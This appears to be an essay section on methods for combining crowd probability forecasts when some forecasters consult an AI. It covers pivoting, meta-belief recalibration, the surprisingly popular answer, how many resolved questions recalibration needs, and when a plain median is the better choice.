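Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, call their method pivoting. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Everyone sees the same set of flips, half of which are heads, and each person also sees an equally large set of their own. On average, people estimate a 60% chance of heads. When they predict the average answer of the others, they give more weight to the flips they know everyone saw, and their predictions average 55%. Going from 55% to 60% therefore moves away from the shared evidence and towards the private evidence.

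If $\bar f$ is the average forecast and $\bar g$ is the average prediction of others' forecasts, the simplest version of the method, the minimal pivot, gives

$$\bar f + (\bar f - \bar g) = 2\bar f - \bar g$$

In the coin example this is 65%, closer to the truth than the average of 60%. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) doubles the correction to get $3\bar f - 2\bar g$, which is exactly 70% here. Rilling proves that, for large crowds that fit the model, this is the largest correction of its kind whose expected squared error never exceeds that of the plain average.

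Rilling tested the methods on twelve data sets, including calorie estimates, trivia and basketball games. Both versions of the pivot beat the plain average on all twelve. On coin flips, they did worst when the better-informed people had all seen the same extra flips. The minimal pivot then cut the error by only 8%, which was not statistically significant, compared with 29% when each person had private flips of their own. An AI that only some forecasters consult creates the same problem. The method treats the AI's evidence as private, but the forecasters who use it share its errors, so those errors don't cancel.

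The result of pivoting also depends on whether people know that others are using the AI. Suppose everyone starts at 50%, sees an AI forecast of 80%, and moves to 65%. If they know the others saw it too, they predict an average of 65%, and pivoting changes nothing. If each person thinks that only they saw it, they might predict an average of 55%. Pivoting then wrongly counts one shared source as a lot of private evidence. The minimal pivot gives 75%, and Rilling's version gives 85%, which is more extreme than the AI's forecast.

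Pivoting is also poorly suited to unlikely events. If people forecast 3% on average and expect others to say 8%, the minimal pivot gives −2%. Palley and Soll found that pivoting helped most when the coin's true chance of heads was near 50% and less when it was near 0% or 100%.

Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, use the same two answers to find a crowd's shared starting point. They fit a straight line that predicts people's guesses about others from their own forecasts. In their model, someone with no private evidence expects the others to agree with them on average, so the shared starting point is where the forecast and the guess are equal. If the line has intercept $b_0$ and slope $b_1$, that point is $b_0/(1-b_1)$.

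For example, an intercept of 0.42 and a slope of 0.4 imply a shared starting point of 70%. The method then extremizes from that point, as other methods do from the base rate, so it would lower an average forecast of 62%. Peker and Wilkening found that their method improved calibration on trivia, art prices and similar tasks. If everyone has seen the same AI forecast and knows that the others have too, the estimated starting point should correctly include that forecast.

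Another method picks an answer instead of a probability. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people to vote and to predict how others will vote, then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly vote yes and expect almost everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg vote no, but expect to be in the minority. No therefore gets more votes than predicted, and the method correctly chooses it.

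Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer. It was wrong 48% less often on state capitals, but only 14% less often on a set of general knowledge questions. The method produces no probability, so it can't be calibrated in the usual sense.

This method can fail if forecasters consult the same AI and it leads members of the informed minority to switch to the wrong answer. Suppose 60% of people vote Yes on the Philadelphia question but, on average, people predict that 75% will. Yes is less popular than predicted, so the method correctly picks No. If half of the No voters then ask an AI that wrongly answers Yes, and switch, the Yes vote rises to 80%. If people don't realize how many others asked the AI and still predict 75%, Yes becomes surprisingly popular and the method wrongly picks it.

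None of these experiments gave people an AI adviser. When forecasters have one, it is probably safest to ask them for their own forecasts and their predictions of others' forecasts before anyone sees the AI's answer. The platform can then correct for the information they already had in common and add the AI's forecast only once.

### Rechecking calibration when the AI changes

The most direct way to correct a crowd's forecasts is to recalibrate them using resolved questions. Turner et al. used a rule with two parameters, the same number as Platt scaling. The right values depend on the forecasters and their sources, so a platform has to refit the parameters when forecasters start using an AI or its developer replaces the model.

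New values take a long time to learn. Suppose a platform's forecasts of 80% come true only 75% of the time. With $n$ such forecasts, the standard error of the observed frequency is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/n}$. For the five-point error to equal two standard errors,

$$n = \frac{4 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} = 256$$

Even with 256 resolved questions, the platform would notice the error only about half the time, because chance is as likely to make the error look smaller as larger. It would need about 500 questions for an 80% chance of noticing. All of these questions must be independent and have forecasts near 80%. A Metaculus tournament in spring 2026 had about 165 yes-or-no questions. If a fifth of the forecasts were near 80%, collecting 256 would take eight such tournaments, and most developers would have changed models several times by then.

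Pooling forecasts from the whole scale is much faster. If forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it takes roughly 270 questions in total to detect that all of them are about five points too high, and about 430 to detect overconfidence of the size above, where 80% should be 75% and 20% should be 25%. However, a pooled test can miss a problem confined to one part of the scale, such as forecasts above 95%.

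The same arithmetic is a reason not to refit too eagerly. After 50 evenly spread questions, the standard error of a fitted extremizing factor is about 0.3, so a crowd that needs no correction could easily get a factor of 1.3 or 0.7 by chance. A sensible compromise is to return to a factor near 1 after a major change and move gradually towards the fitted value as questions resolve.

Platforms can do some checks before any questions resolve. When a developer releases a new model, the platform can run the old and new versions side by side on open questions. If the new one is consistently more extreme, the old correction is probably wrong. An AI can also forecast every open question on several platforms, so platforms may be able to measure its calibration long before that of its users. They still need to check the crowd, because its combined forecast can be overconfident even when the AI is calibrated.

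Researchers have hardly studied refitting after a model change. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* lists calibration under changing conditions as work still to do. The closest evidence is indirect. Recalibration kept only a little over half its benefit when Bridgewater's researchers fitted it to an older set of questions, and Byun and Wilder's weights sometimes failed badly on a new topic.

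### When to use a plain median

A new platform, or one whose forecasters have just changed how they use AI, may have only a few dozen relevant resolved questions. The median is then a reasonable choice because it has no parameters to fit. It is also less sensitive to outliers than the mean. If nine people say 10% and one says 100%, the mean is 19% and the median is 10%. For the same reason, the median limits the influence of forecasters who copy an AI, as long as they are a minority.

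The median is useful because it fails less badly than the mean, not because it is usually more accurate. In Rilling's comparison, it beat the mean on one of the twelve data sets, tied on another and did worse on ten, usually by a small margin. Its advantage is clearest when some answers are absurd. The Zurich students' mean estimate of Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometer and their median was 130, against a true figure of 184.

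Platforms also have to decide which forecasts to take the median of. In the example with five people and an AI, each person first forecasts 60% and the AI forecasts 80%. The median of these six forecasts is 60%, far below the right answer of 96.8%. The median of the people's revised forecasts is much closer, at 85.7%, because each person has added the AI's evidence to their own. But if the AI's forecast is worthless and the five people all read the same article, 60% is right and the revised median is badly overconfident.

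A platform with little data could publish the median of the revised forecasts if the AI has a good forecasting record, and the median of people's first forecasts if it doesn't. Either way, it should store all the forecasts, because it will eventually need the first ones to fit a rule for combining forecasts.

### Which recommendations have evidence behind them

Most of the evidence for these recommendations comes from crowds without AI, and some of the recommendations are only inferences.

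| Recommendation | Tests without AI | Tests with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Collect forecasts before people see others' | Improved the consensus on Estimize | Averaging beat two models' own revisions on 31 questions |
| Fit weights and recalibrate on resolved questions | Worked in the Good Judgment Project | Worked on photographs and neuroscience abstracts |
| Ask people to predict others' answers | Worked on trivia, prices and coin flips | None |
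| Use a median when data are scarce | Usually slightly worse than the mean | Worse than the mean for Douven's 15 models |
| Count a shared AI once | Inferred from probability theory | None |
| Log AI use and refit after changes | Inferred | Indirect evidence only |

A platform could test the inferred recommendations itself. For each new question, it could randomly assign forecasters to see the AI's forecast before entering their own, after entering their own, or never. It could then compute a separate aggregate for each group and compare the aggregates question by question. Detecting a small difference could take more than 500 questions, which a large platform could run but most single experiments could not.
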